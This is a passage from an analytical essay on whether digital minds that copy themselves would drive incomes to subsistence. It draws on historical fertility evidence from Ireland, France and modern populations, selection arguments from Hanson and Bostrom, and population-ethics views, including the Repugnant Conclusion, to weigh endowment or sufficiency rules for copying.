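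Mokyr challenged the Malthusian explanation of Irish poverty in *Why Ireland Starved*. He compared counties statistically and found little evidence that those with less land per person were poorer, as they should have been if too many people on too little land had made Ireland poor. He put more weight on other causes, including a lack of capital. He also found, as Boyer notes, that the availability of cottage industry made no difference to how likely women were to marry, although it would have given couples another way to support themselves.

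Mokyr's comparison is good evidence that crowding does not explain which parts of Ireland were poorest. It is weaker evidence about whether crowding made Ireland as a whole poorer. People could move out of the poorest counties, and the country might have been richer with fewer people even if crowding explained little of the difference between counties.

The Famine also shows a danger that average income doesn't measure. Families who lived almost entirely on one crop had no reserve when it failed, and digital minds on subsistence incomes would have no reserve either.

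After the Famine, Irish farming families increasingly left the whole holding to one child. The others had to emigrate, find work elsewhere or stay at home unmarried. By 1911 roughly a quarter of middle-aged people in Ireland had never married. Those who did marry still had large families, so the new practice did not put the burden of each extra child on the parents. Much of it fell on the children without land, who often left the country.

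In the equivalent arrangement among digital minds, a creator would keep all her property and send her copies out to live on their wages. Her wealth would stay intact however many copies she made. Unlike Irish emigrants, the copies might not find higher wages elsewhere.

### Equal division in France

France took the opposite approach during the Revolution. Before 1793, many regions let parents leave most of their property to one heir. The new laws gave every child, including daughters, an equal share. The social scientist Frédéric Le Play later blamed these laws for the country's unusually early fall in births. He argued that fathers could no longer keep a large family together on an undivided farm.

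In *Revolutionary Transition*, Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026) estimate that the reforms reduced the number of children per woman by 0.5, and say that parents' desire to avoid breaking up their land was a key reason. In a 2023 draft, they estimated a reduction of 0.6 to 0.7. For that estimate, they mapped pre-Revolutionary inheritance customs across the whole country and linked them to records of 20,332 women from 39 rural municipalities, counting only children who survived to age six.

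Among women who had finished having children by 1793, those in single-heir areas had an average of 2.9 surviving children, and those in areas where parents already had to divide their property had 2.2. The gap had been roughly constant for decades, but it narrowed for women who were still fertile when the law changed and had closed for those born after 1790, who spent all their childbearing years under the new law. Family trees from a genealogy website, covering 11,649 women across many more places, gave similar results.

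Equal division doesn't automatically give parents a reason to have fewer children. Gay and colleagues explain their result with a model in which parents care about their own consumption and their children's total income, and in which a farm produces nothing unless it exceeds some minimum size. If a farm of size L goes to n children in equal parts, the land that is left over for production, after each plot has met the minimum, is

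L − n × minimum.

If a farm has 100 units of land and each heir uses up a minimum of 30, one heir has 70 units of productive land left. Two heirs have 40 between them, three have 10, and four have none. When one heir inherits the whole farm, the family loses only 30 units, and the heir's brothers and sisters can stay on as workers.

The minimum greatly affects how many children parents in the model choose to have. The first row below uses Gay and colleagues' illustrative values, and the other rows apply the same equations with a smaller minimum. An average of 1 child per household keeps the number of households constant if each child starts a household.

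| Minimum size of a productive plot | Children per household, equal division | Children per household, single heir |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With no minimum, equal division has no effect. This may help explain how dividing land could discourage births in France but not in Ireland, where potatoes let a family live on a very small plot. It also suggests Malthus was wrong to expect small plots to have the same effect in both countries.

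Critics of Le Play point out that other countries adopted similar laws without a fall in births. Gay and colleagues reply that the laws should matter most where many families own a little land, as in France, and hardly at all where a few people own most of it, as in England and Prussia. They don't claim that inheritance law was the only cause, and French births were already falling before 1793. Their regional comparison is persuasive about the timing, though only 15 of the 39 municipalities had single-heir rules.

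The study doesn't show that smaller families made French farmers richer. Nobody has measured precisely how the law changed the distribution of land, and one historian wrote in 1903 that some properties had become too small to live on.

A creator of copies would usually lack the French parents' motive to limit their number of children, because money can be split into very small parts without losing value, and a copy that earns its running cost can survive without property. In the model, the minimum property a copy needs is zero, so a creator who cared about her copies' total income would make as many under equal division as without it.

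She might behave more like a French farmer if her wealth lost value when divided, as a data centre would if it had to be a certain size to run efficiently. But she and her copies could own shares in it instead, and since they start with the same values, they might find it easier than French heirs did to manage it together.

A creator might also hold back because she cares about how much each copy has, rather than how much they have in total. Another possible reason is that she would lose half her wealth as soon as she split, whereas French parents could keep much of their land until they died. The selection Hanson expects would weaken both motives over time.

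### When the creator has to pay

The English and French studies both suggest that people have fewer children when they must pay more of the cost, but the effects are moderate. The French fall of 0.5 children is about 17 percent of the pre-reform average in single-heir areas, and Boyer's estimates for England range from 9 to 25 percent. Whatever the financial rules, parents in both countries had to spend years raising each child. A creator can skip those years, so money is nearly all she gives up to make a copy, and a rule about who pays should affect her decision much more than it affected theirs.

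It also matters whether a rule sets a condition for starting a family or a charge for each child. Under the household custom and the marriage laws, couples who met the condition could have any number of children without meeting any further requirement. France's inheritance law came closer to a charge for each child, but it worked only through property, so it gave parents with nothing to leave no reason to have fewer. Similarly, a rule that splits a digital mind's endowment equally among its copies gives a mind with no endowment no reason to make fewer. A sufficiency rule closes this gap by requiring a fixed sum for every new mind, but it also bars minds that can't afford the sum from making any copies.

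In Württemberg, some people responded to a ban of that kind by leaving, and others had children without permission, although village councils and church courts watched them closely. A copy of a digital mind would be much easier to conceal than a baby in a village of a thousand people.

There is much less evidence about incomes than about births. None of the five cases shows that requiring parents to pay caused wages to rise. Any effect would have taken decades to appear, and by then emigration and industry had also changed wages. A rule that prevented the copying of digital minds would affect wages almost at once.

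## Falling human fertility and the case that selection will reverse it

In the two centuries after Malthus wrote, birth rates fell far more than any of these laws and customs can explain. Most countries became much richer and their people had fewer children, although no government required parents to endow each child. If people with more money choose smaller families, digital minds with high wages might also choose to make few copies, which would keep wages high without an endowment rule.

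Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Before it, richer people tended to have more children. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* cites a collection of about 15,000 English wills, in which the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. As countries industrialised, the relationship generally reversed.

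### How far births have fallen

A fertility rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. James's *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (2026) puts the world rate at about 2.2 today. Populations need a rate of roughly 2.1 to replace themselves. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026) reports that 131 of the 237 countries and areas the United Nations tracks are below that level and are home to about 68 percent of the world's people.

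Global fertility may have just fallen below replacement level. The UN's figure for 2026 is 2.23 children per woman. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a calculation by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick that puts it at 2.19 at most, slightly below the 2.20 they think is needed to keep the population stable. They concede that the difference is small and subject to measurement error. They expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, whereas the UN expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084.

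Very low fertility has spread beyond rich countries. In 2025 the fertility rate was 1.51 births per woman in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. At Thailand's rate, each generation would be about two-fifths the size of the one before.

### Would the same causes stop copying?

Researchers still disagree about why births fell. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) lists possible causes including higher incomes, women's paid work, fewer child deaths and better contraception. The cost of education is another common explanation. Whether human history is a guide to digital minds depends on which of these causes would also apply to a mind whose copies start as trained adults.

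When skilled work pays well, parents have a reason to have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling. A copy of a digital lawyer already knows the law, so whoever makes the copies doesn't have to choose between a few trained ones and many untrained ones.

Women's wages matter because raising a child takes time. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* describes the economist Gary Becker's theory that higher earnings make children more affordable but also raise the cost of the hours a parent spends away from work. If a child takes three years of a parent's working time, the parent gives up 6 in earnings at a wage of 2 a year and 30 at a wage of 10. If copying a digital mind takes a day, the original gives up only about 0.03 even at the higher wage, and the copy can start earning 10 a year immediately, so higher wages make copying more attractive.

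When child mortality falls, parents can have fewer births and still raise as many children to adulthood. In a village where half of all children died young, a couple needed four births on average to have two survivors. Someone who creates digital minds with a reliable copying process never needs extra copies to make up for early deaths. Lower mortality also can't explain why couples in Thailand or Colombia now have fewer than two children on average.

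Contraception is the most troublesome case for the Malthusian forecast. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that most people have no great desire for reproductive success for its own sake. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. People want sex, and many want to bring up children, but contraception lets them have sex without having children. A digital mind would never copy itself by accident, so the number of copies would depend on how many somebody wanted. An emulation of a typical modern adult might want none. Hanson says it is hard to predict whether emulations would value copies more or less than people value children.

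But a copy can be profitable, which a child in a rich country usually isn't. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that modern societies have made large families more expensive and childlessness easier. For digital minds, cheaper hardware would make copying less expensive, and a mind that declined to copy itself would give up a return on its money. The historical objection therefore works only if almost every capable mind prefers not to make a profitable copy, since a few willing minds can fill a trade with their copies.

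### The argument from selection

Even if most minds did refuse, their refusal might not last. The argument for this applies to humans too:

1. People differ in how many children they are disposed to have.
2. Children tend to resemble their parents in this, through genes, upbringing or both.
3. People who have more children contribute more members to the next generation, so their disposition becomes more common.

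The process repeats until those who reproduce most are the majority. If nothing else changes, average fertility rises until scarce resources stop it.

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) presents an economic model of where natural selection on preferences ends up when population size depends on what people choose. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise reproductive success with the resources available, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. People in this equilibrium behave as if they gave the well-being of each future generation the same weight as their own.

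The largest sustainable population can also have a fair amount of capital per person. As Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving*, Hansson and Stuart suggest that harsh environments select for a stronger preference for saving, which leads to fewer people on the land and more capital for each.

Hanson used this model in his 1994 essay to argue that the declining populations of Europe were "a temporary aberration" caused by rapid change in the human environment. He gave little weight to centuries of rising wealth per head, because a few centuries are only about a dozen generations. He recommended the same paper in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), where he asked whether our descendants would want what we want.

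Bostrom similarly calls the present an "evolutionary disequilibrium". If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects humans would probably evolve either a direct desire for many offspring or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture could have the same effect faster if groups that favour large families passed on their beliefs. He concludes that the last two hundred years don't refute Malthus, because incomes rose while preferences lagged behind and humans could only reproduce slowly.

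### Evidence from human families

Bostrom and Hanson both cite the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control. Hutterite women had nine children on average. If all nine grew up and had families of the same size, the group would multiply by 4.5 every generation. With 30-year generations, a group that began as 1 percent of a population would become the majority after about 92 years if the number of people outside the group stayed constant. Bostrom's source for the sect's growth dates from 1953, so it is not evidence about Hutterite families today.

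Smaller differences exist in the general population. Bostrom cites a twin study in which Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive success than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35 percent lower reproductive success than women with under seven years of schooling.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. Collins and Page report that most estimates for fertility in modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, the estimate was near zero before the demographic transition and rose as high as 0.4 to 0.5 during it, perhaps because family size had begun to depend on what people wanted. Another Danish study found that the 8.8 percent of people who had at least four siblings produced 15.1 percent of their cohort's births.

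Collins and Page put heritability into the UN's population projections, with an equation that breeders use for farm animals:

rise in fertility per generation = heritability × (average family size among children − average number of children per woman).

The two averages differ because large families supply more of the children. If one woman has four children and another has none, the average per woman is two, but every child grows up in a family of four. With the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page assume, the gap is always one child. At a heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation once a country has completed the transition. A country at 1.5 would return to 2.1 in 60 years.

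| Projection for 2100 | Without heritability | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility rate | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility rate | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The UN has since cut its own projection for 2100 to 10.18 billion, so both population figures now look high. The equation also predicts a steady recovery that rich countries haven't experienced.

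Genetic data confirm that selection is continuing, though slowly. Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. People whose genes predicted more education had fewer children. He estimated that this selection lowers education by about six weeks per generation, far less than schooling rose over the same period. He warned against projecting the result beyond one generation.

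*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern among 109,120 Icelanders. The researchers gave each person a genetic score for education. Women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, about 3 percent of the average, mainly because they started having children later. The average score has fallen by about 0.010 standard deviations a decade, a rate at which a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years. However, the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and the full genetic component may be falling two to three times as fast.

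Both studies concern education, so they are only indirect evidence about the desire for children. But they show that even measurable selection changes a human population slowly.

### Children who leave and cultures that spread

A child of a large family may choose a small one. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, a 2022 reply to Collins and Page and others, shows what this does to the selection argument. Suppose some women have an above-average number of daughters, and that each daughter keeps her mother's preference with a certain probability. If nobody joins from outside, the high-fertility group shrinks whenever

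daughters per woman × probability that a daughter keeps the preference < 1.

In one of the paper's examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 percent of those daughters keep the preference for high fertility. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility group. The population eventually shrinks by about 1.3 percent a generation, even though daughters closely resemble their mothers and the high-fertility group's birth rate is above replacement.

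A group like the Hutterites in Bostrom's source would keep growing even if many of its children left. With 4.5 daughters per woman, it grows as long as more than 22 percent of the daughters stay and have equally large families. Growth would stop only if most of the children left or families got smaller.

The 2022 paper finds that high-fertility families are getting smaller. It compares women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two of these countries. In India, it fell in each of 16 groups defined by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20 percent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

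Cultural change can also outweigh ongoing selection. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet women in Europe and the United States began having their first child much later in the second half of the twentieth century. Collins and Page accept that births could stay low if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. They think fertility could still recover if the people who have large families despite modern life are also the least affected by the next such lifestyle.

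Hanson doubts that selection will soon reverse the fall in human fertility. In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that this effect should appear now when it did not appear during the long declines of Greece and Rome or the last few centuries of falling births. One author he criticises replied that anyone offering a cultural explanation must show how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates with every generation.

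A few generations of data can't settle whether selection will reverse the fall in human fertility. Culture may well keep fertility low for a long time despite selection, and Hanson's own 1994 argument allowed for that. He thought the economy might soon grow faster than humans could reproduce, in which case wealth per head would rise whatever people's values were.

### Why copying makes selection stronger

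Copying weakens the two main obstacles to selection, imperfect inheritance and long generations. A copy starts with all of its original's values, whereas a child inherits half of each parent's genes and picks up values from school, friends and strangers. Bostrom adds that engineers could check repeatedly that a copy was identical before running it. Generations are also much shorter, since a copy can copy itself at once.

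The breeder's equation implies that, with a heritability of 0.3 and a generation of 30 years, selection closes 1 percent of the gap between the population's average and the parents' average each year. If copies of digital minds inherited everything and a generation lasted one year, selection would be a hundred times as fast and would close the whole gap in a year.

Inheritance would still be imperfect, because minds change after they are copied. Bostrom notes that learning, growth and new ideas could alter a mind's character. Hanson expects members of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from one another, including in their values. Because copies think alike, a bad experience or a good argument might also put many of them off copying at the same time. Any that still wanted copies could start the process again.

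Hanson's point that unrestrained copiers lose out in the long run applies here. Because copies cost money, he expects selection to favour minds that get the highest long-run return on their money. Suppose setting up a copy costs 1, and wages have fallen until a copy earns only its running cost. One lineage spends all 100 of its capital on copies. A second invests its 100 at 10 percent and spends half of each year's return on copies. The second lineage has made 108 copies after 15 years. After 50 years it has made 1,047 and its capital has grown to 1,147, while the first still has 100 copies and no capital.

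As long as wages are well above running cost, a copy is a good investment, so the patient lineage copies quickly as well. It slows down when another copy would no longer pay for itself. Selection of this kind therefore pushes wages down to running cost but no further. Hanson expects it to remove spending on "frills" that don't add to long-run productivity. It might also remove the wish for children, since raising a new mind from infancy would rarely be worth the expense when adults are so cheap to copy. He thinks that wish would be among the hardest human values to change.

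### One willing mind in a hundred

Take the 100 minds of the earlier model, each earning a wage of 10. One is willing to copy itself, and its lineage doubles every year. The other 99 never copy themselves or shut down.

| Year | Copying lineage | Its share of all minds | Population growth that year | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | – | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% | 9.95 |
| 3 | 8 | 7% | 4% | 9.7 |
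| 6 | 64 | 39% | 24% | 7.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 56% | 39% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% | 84% | 3.0 |

The 1 percent of minds that want to copy themselves become a majority after seven years. In the first year, however, 99 percent of minds have no interest in copying, the population grows by only 1 percent and wages hardly move. Low average fertility among humans is similarly weak evidence about future fertility, because it describes the current mixture of people, and that mixture can change.

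Starting with fewer willing minds only delays the result. If one in a million were willing, they would need 20 years to become the majority.

Loss of interest in copying matters more. Suppose that each year, after the lineage doubles, 30 percent of its willing members permanently lose interest. The number of willing minds then grows by 40 percent a year instead of 100 percent. So many former copiers join the unwilling that the willing never become a majority, and their share levels off at 40 percent. But the total population still ends up growing by 40 percent a year for as long as there is room. To stop the growth, more than half of the willing minds would have to lose interest every year.

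Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It may lose its resources and die out, or it may keep them while its share of the population shrinks. If each of the 100 original minds owns 1 percent of the land, the second happens to the 99 who never copy themselves. When copying stops at 10,000 minds, they are 1 percent of the population and still own 99 percent of the land. Each has an income of 101, up from 20 at the start, while a typical member of the copying lineage has 1.01. Bostrom doubts that such a minority could protect its property forever.

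### What an endowment rule changes

Bostrom considers two ways of steering this kind of selection. The first is to prevent minds with the unwanted preferences from arising, which he rejects as the main remedy because some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves. The second is to change which traits are advantageous, for example through taxes and subsidies. An endowment rule would be the second kind, since it changes what a lineage needs in order to grow.

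In the same example, with profit-seeking creators and a law that counts wages towards the floor, the rules have these effects:

| Rule | Copying stops in | Minds | Copying lineage's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence-only | year 14 | 10,000 | 99% | 1 |
| Floor of 2 | year 12 | 2,500 | 96% | 2 |
| Floor of 4 | year 10 | 625 | 84% | 4 |
| Average share, equal start | at once | 100 | 1% | 10 |

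A fixed minimum endowment sets the population size at which growth stops, but the lineage willing to copy itself still fills nearly all the new places. Only the average-share rule keeps that lineage from becoming the majority, because it forbids all copying.

If the creator must provide the endowment as capital, the rule also slows the process. Suppose saving for endowments lengthens each doubling from one year to five. The 1 percent would then need about 33 years to become a majority. That is still quick by human standards, but it would give a government more time to notice.

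The rule also changes which minds do best. Without a floor, minds that will accept the lowest income have an advantage. With a floor of 2, being willing to live on 1 doesn't let a mind make more copies unless it can evade the law. If endowments must come from savings, the advantage passes to lineages that earn a lot and spend little. Suppose each mind has a wage of 2 and an endowment that pays another 2, and spends 1 on running costs. If it spends the remaining 3 on enjoyment, it makes no copies, but if it invests that money at 5 percent, it can endow a copy with capital of 40 after about ten and a half years. Minds that spend their surplus therefore become a shrinking share of the population, even though they keep their guaranteed income. Bostrom fears a similar process on a larger scale, in which selection leaves only minds that work without pause and have given up humour, art, friendship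 and play.

A custom of making few copies weakens as the minds that follow it become a minority, whereas a law can bind minds that would rather not obey it, provided it has enough support to survive. With one vote per mind, the copying lineage in the example would have a majority after seven years. It could then vote to lower the floor, five years before a floor of 2 would first stop its growth. If creators had to share their votes with their copies, the lineage would still have one vote in a hundred. Even then, Bostrom argues that without global coordination, a country that restrained its own minds would lose ground to less restrained rivals.

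## Whether a large population on subsistence incomes is a bad outcome

An endowment rule raises incomes by preventing some minds from existing. In the earlier model, a floor of twice running cost prevents the creation of 7,500 minds that could have covered their running costs. Whether this is a good trade depends on what life is like on a subsistence income, and on whether more lives can make up for poorer ones.

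### Hanson's case for poor lives

People often ask Hanson why the thought of trillions of emulations on near-subsistence wages doesn't horrify him. In *Lift Up Your Eyes*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he answers that poor people's lives usually contain plenty of joy, though less than rich people's, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. He cites a ranking of the world's happiest nations headed by Nigeria and Mexico, and adds that even in poor countries, far more people call themselves very or quite happy than not.

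Hanson (2000) holds that most people in the past lived near subsistence. If so, anyone who thinks such lives aren't worth living must think the same about the lives of most of our ancestors.

Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that, in surveys, poor people don't share the romantic view some others have of life on very little. Someone can find poverty miserable and still be glad to be alive, so this doesn't refute Hanson. But human "subsistence" is a weak guide to a digital mind's. Mexico is not a subsistence economy, and English labourers lived well above bare survival even in 1650, whereas a digital mind with an income of 1 has no such margin.

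Hanson also relies on what the minds themselves would think. He takes a mind's decision to make many copies as evidence that it prefers more copies to richer ones, and he expects selection to favour minds that "value life even when life is hard". In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject this future to parents who disown a child, and says that foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industrial society. He asks critics to find out what the new era's typical residents enjoy and take pride in before rejecting it, but accepts that critics who still reject it after doing so might be right.

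### Constant work and manufactured approval

Bostrom and his co-authors worry less about low pay than about minds that work as hard as possible and are ended when they stop being profitable. According to the summary of his book in *Superintelligence 18*, such minds might live much like slaves even if nobody legally owned them, and selection might favour those that liked living that way.

A commenter on the same post objects that a low wage is not like slavery. Emulations might have to work long hours, but they need never be hungry, cold or ill, and their surroundings would look luxurious to us. That is a fair point about comfort, but it doesn't address the short lives. Shulman and Bostrom note that if death is bad in itself, not only because it cuts off future life, rapid replacement causes more harm per year lived.

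The two sides also disagree about how much a mind's approval proves. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motivations, and they think an AI capable of informed consent shouldn't be put to work without it. But they don't think consent is enough. Suppose one candidate in a thousand would agree to a miserable life, and a firm makes 10,000 copies of that candidate. All 10,000 may approve of having been created, but their approval shows only that the firm chose to copy a candidate who would agree.

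Hanson could reply that human preferences have a similar origin. On his account, evolution gave us our taste for comfort, leisure and friendship because these helped our ancestors' populations grow, and we don't dismiss people's satisfaction with their lives for that reason. But a firm choosing which mind to copy profits from getting a particular answer, so its workers' approval is weaker evidence than approval from people nobody selected for giving it.

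### How a poor mind could live well

A digital mind might have a good life on a subsistence income. *Turning the repugnant conclusion into utopia* (2009), a blog post responding to Hanson, argues that even if the world held as many minds as its resources allow, their lives need not be barely worth living. Engineers could design each mind to be very happy with the small amount of computing it received.

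Shulman and Bostrom explain why human happiness may be a poor guide to how happy a mind could be. We enjoy food less as our hunger fades, and boredom dulls most pleasures that we repeat. Evolution may also have made pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, whereas no single meal improves them nearly as much. Engineers of digital minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and could perhaps make pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

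But designers would have to want happy minds, and those minds would have to survive competition. Suppose a contented design costs 1.02 a year to run and an otherwise identical, equally productive design costs 1. When the wage falls to 1, the contented mind earns 0.02 a year less than it costs to run, so profit-seeking creators choose the other design. If contentment cost nothing, competition would neither favour nor remove it. If it made a mind more than 2 percent more productive, it would spread despite its cost.

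Nobody knows which of these cases is realistic. *Superintelligence 18* lists considerations from Bostrom's book, including whether happiness helps people work harder and how far selection would favour those who enjoy work. Competition might recreate the imbalance between pain and pleasure if a mind could lose its livelihood through one bad mistake but could not gain as much from any single success.

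Hanson also thinks investors could try to change a mind's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting it from the same point after each attempt. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects ordinary human values are varied enough to make it unnecessary, but he thinks someone would probably do it if it worked.

Bostrom warns that in the very long run the most productive minds might not be conscious. The economy could then keep growing with nobody to benefit from it.

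An income floor would give contented designs some protection, but only if the floor is a fixed amount. If every mind must receive 2 a year, a contented mind that costs 1.02 to run can pay the extra 0.02 out of its spare income. Its creator provides 2 either way and has no reason to prefer the cheaper design. If the law instead requires twice the running cost, the contented mind must receive 2.04, and the creator again saves money by choosing the cheaper design.

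### Comparing 10,000 minds with 2,500

We can now compare the two populations that the model produced when creators sought profit, 10,000 minds with an income of 1 and 2,500 with an income of 2. The comparison leaves out the owners. It needs a way of turning income into welfare, meaning how well a mind's life goes. Let

yearly welfare = ln(income/z),

where ln is the natural logarithm and z is the neutral income, at which a year of life is neither good nor bad for the mind that lives it. Welfare is positive above z and negative below it. Each doubling of income adds the same amount, about 0.69, so an extra unit of income matters more to a poor mind than to a rich one. *Re Re Re Pritchard on Liberal Happiness*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats human happiness as rising with income in this way. Digital minds might be quite different, so the formula is only an illustration.

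The total view in population ethics ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. It gives these results:

| Neutral income z | Total welfare, 10,000 minds at income 1 | Total welfare, 2,500 minds at income 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,931 | 3,466 |
| 0.8 | 2,231 | 2,291 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,733 |
| 1.2 | −1,823 | 1,277 |

The larger population is the better outcome if z is below about 0.79 and the worse one if z is higher. Hanson's claim that poor lives are well worth living amounts to a claim that z is low. The 2009 blog post proposes lowering z by design. If Bostrom's fears are right, z could be above 1, and each extra mind on a subsistence income would make the world worse.

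Adding up welfare in this way counts every copy in full. Bostrom and Shulman accept this even for exact duplicates, because they think running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal.

The total view needn't choose between these two populations. With a floor of f, profit-seeking creators make 10,000/f² minds, so total welfare is

10,000 × ln(f/z)/f²,

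which is highest when f is about 1.65 times z. If z is 0.8, the best floor is about 1.32. It allows about 5,750 minds and a total of 2,874, well above either figure in the table. If z is below about 0.61, the best floor would be less than running cost, so a subsistence-only rule does best among rules of this kind. The total view therefore supports a sufficiency rule when subsistence lives are only slightly good, and a more generous one when they are bad.

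Frequent shutdowns can change the result. Suppose z is 0.5 and each shutdown subtracts 0.5 from the total. If the 10,000 minds last a year each, their yearly total falls from 6,931 to 1,931. If the 2,500 minds last ten years each, perhaps because they can save, their yearly total falls only from 3,466 to 3,341. The smaller population then has the higher total, even though life on a subsistence income is well worth living.

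### The Repugnant Conclusion

Many people reject the total view because it implies that for any world full of happy people, some much larger world whose people have lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out this implication and called it the Repugnant Conclusion.

In the model, if z is 0.99, a mind with a subsistence income of 1 has a welfare of only 0.01. Yet about 175,000 such minds would have the same total welfare as 2,500 minds with an income of 2. The land in the model couldn't support that many, but a larger economy could. But if z is 0.1, a mind with a subsistence income has a welfare of 2.3, and a world full of such minds isn't an example of the Repugnant Conclusion.

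Michael Huemer defends the conclusion in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), partly with what he calls the benign addition proof. We can follow its reasoning with z at 0.5:

1. Begin with 2,500 minds that have a welfare of 1.39 each.
2. Raise each of them to 1.40 and add 7,500 minds at 0.10. The original minds are better off and the new ones have lives worth living, so this seems to be an improvement.
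3. Now change everyone's welfare to 0.69. The total rises from 4,250 to 6,931, the average rises too, and all 10,000 minds are equal. This also seems to be an improvement.

If each step makes things better, 10,000 minds on subsistence incomes are a better outcome than the original 2,500. With larger numbers, the same steps favor a population whose lives are barely worth living, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid it, one must reject a step or deny that two improvements in a row add up to an improvement. Huemer argues that the theories designed to avoid the conclusion have even less plausible consequences, so we should give up the intuition against it.

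The second step is the easiest to question because it treats the newcomers as a pure addition, when in the model they lower existing minds' wages. The argument can still show which population is better, but not that free copying would produce that population without harming anyone.

### Other ways to rank populations

The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare. By this standard, the outcome with 2,500 minds is always better, because doubling every income adds 0.69 to the average whatever z is. The best of the rules compared earlier is the average-share rule, which kept 100 minds at an income of 20. A single mind with all the economy's land would be better still, with an income of 200.

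The main objection to the average view is that adding miserable lives can count as an improvement. If 1,000 minds have a welfare of −2 each, adding another 1,000 at −1 raises the average to −1.5, even though it only adds suffering.

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life before adding up the total. A new mind then improves the world only if its welfare exceeds that level. With z at 0.5 and a critical level of 0.5, the 10,000 minds score 1,931 and the 2,500 score 2,216, which reverses the total view's ranking.

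In the model, adding a critical level has the same effect as raising the neutral income. A critical level of 0.5 raises the effective neutral income, z, from 0.5 to 0.82, and the best floor becomes about 1.36 instead of bare running cost. Critical-level views therefore tend to support a sufficiency rule, even if subsistence lives are good for those who live them.

However, they also imply that creating a miserable life can be better than creating a large enough number of modestly good ones. At a critical level of 0.5, creating 100 minds with a welfare of 0.4 lowers the score by 10, while creating one with a welfare of −5 lowers it by only 5.5. If a creator had to do one or the other, she should create the suffering mind under this view. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

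Sufficientarians think the most important thing is whether everyone has enough. If enough means an income of 1.5, all 10,000 minds in the larger population fall short and none of the 2,500 in the smaller one do. If it means 1, nobody falls short in either population, and sufficientarians need a further principle to choose between them. Their view naturally supports a sufficiency rule set at the chosen threshold. It also gives a strong reason to require capital rather than expected wages, so that minds whose skills go out of date still have enough.

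The threshold is hard to justify for the same reasons that a sufficient endowment is hard to define. A more serious objection is that if only shortfalls matter, an empty world is as good as one with 2,500 flourishing minds, and creating a million excellent lives would make things worse if one mind fell slightly short as a result.

Person-affecting views start from the interests of those who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, people have no duty to create good new lives and must not create them if doing so would harm existing minds. The original 100 minds, whose wages fall, could therefore object to every rule that allows copying without compensating them.

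A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* says that limiting population to secure abundance leaves those who don't yet exist in the worst possible poverty. But a mind that is never created can't be poor. Strict person-affecting views also have a difficulty, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with climate change, because such views would give us no moral reason to prevent harm to future generations.

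On some less strict views, there is no reason to create good lives but a strong reason to avoid creating bad ones. A subsistence-only rule is then acceptable only if z is reliably below 1 and the newcomers don't harm anyone else.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest hedging between moral views. In their example, a future in which digital minds had 99.99 percent of resources and humans had 0.01 percent would be nearly ideal on the total view, and might still be excellent for humans because total wealth would be so large. A similar arrangement could work for the original minds in the model, since making up their lost wages would take less than a tenth of the owners' income even after free copying. This would answer the person-affecting objection for the original minds without reducing the population, but it wouldn't help the other 9,900 if their lives were bad.
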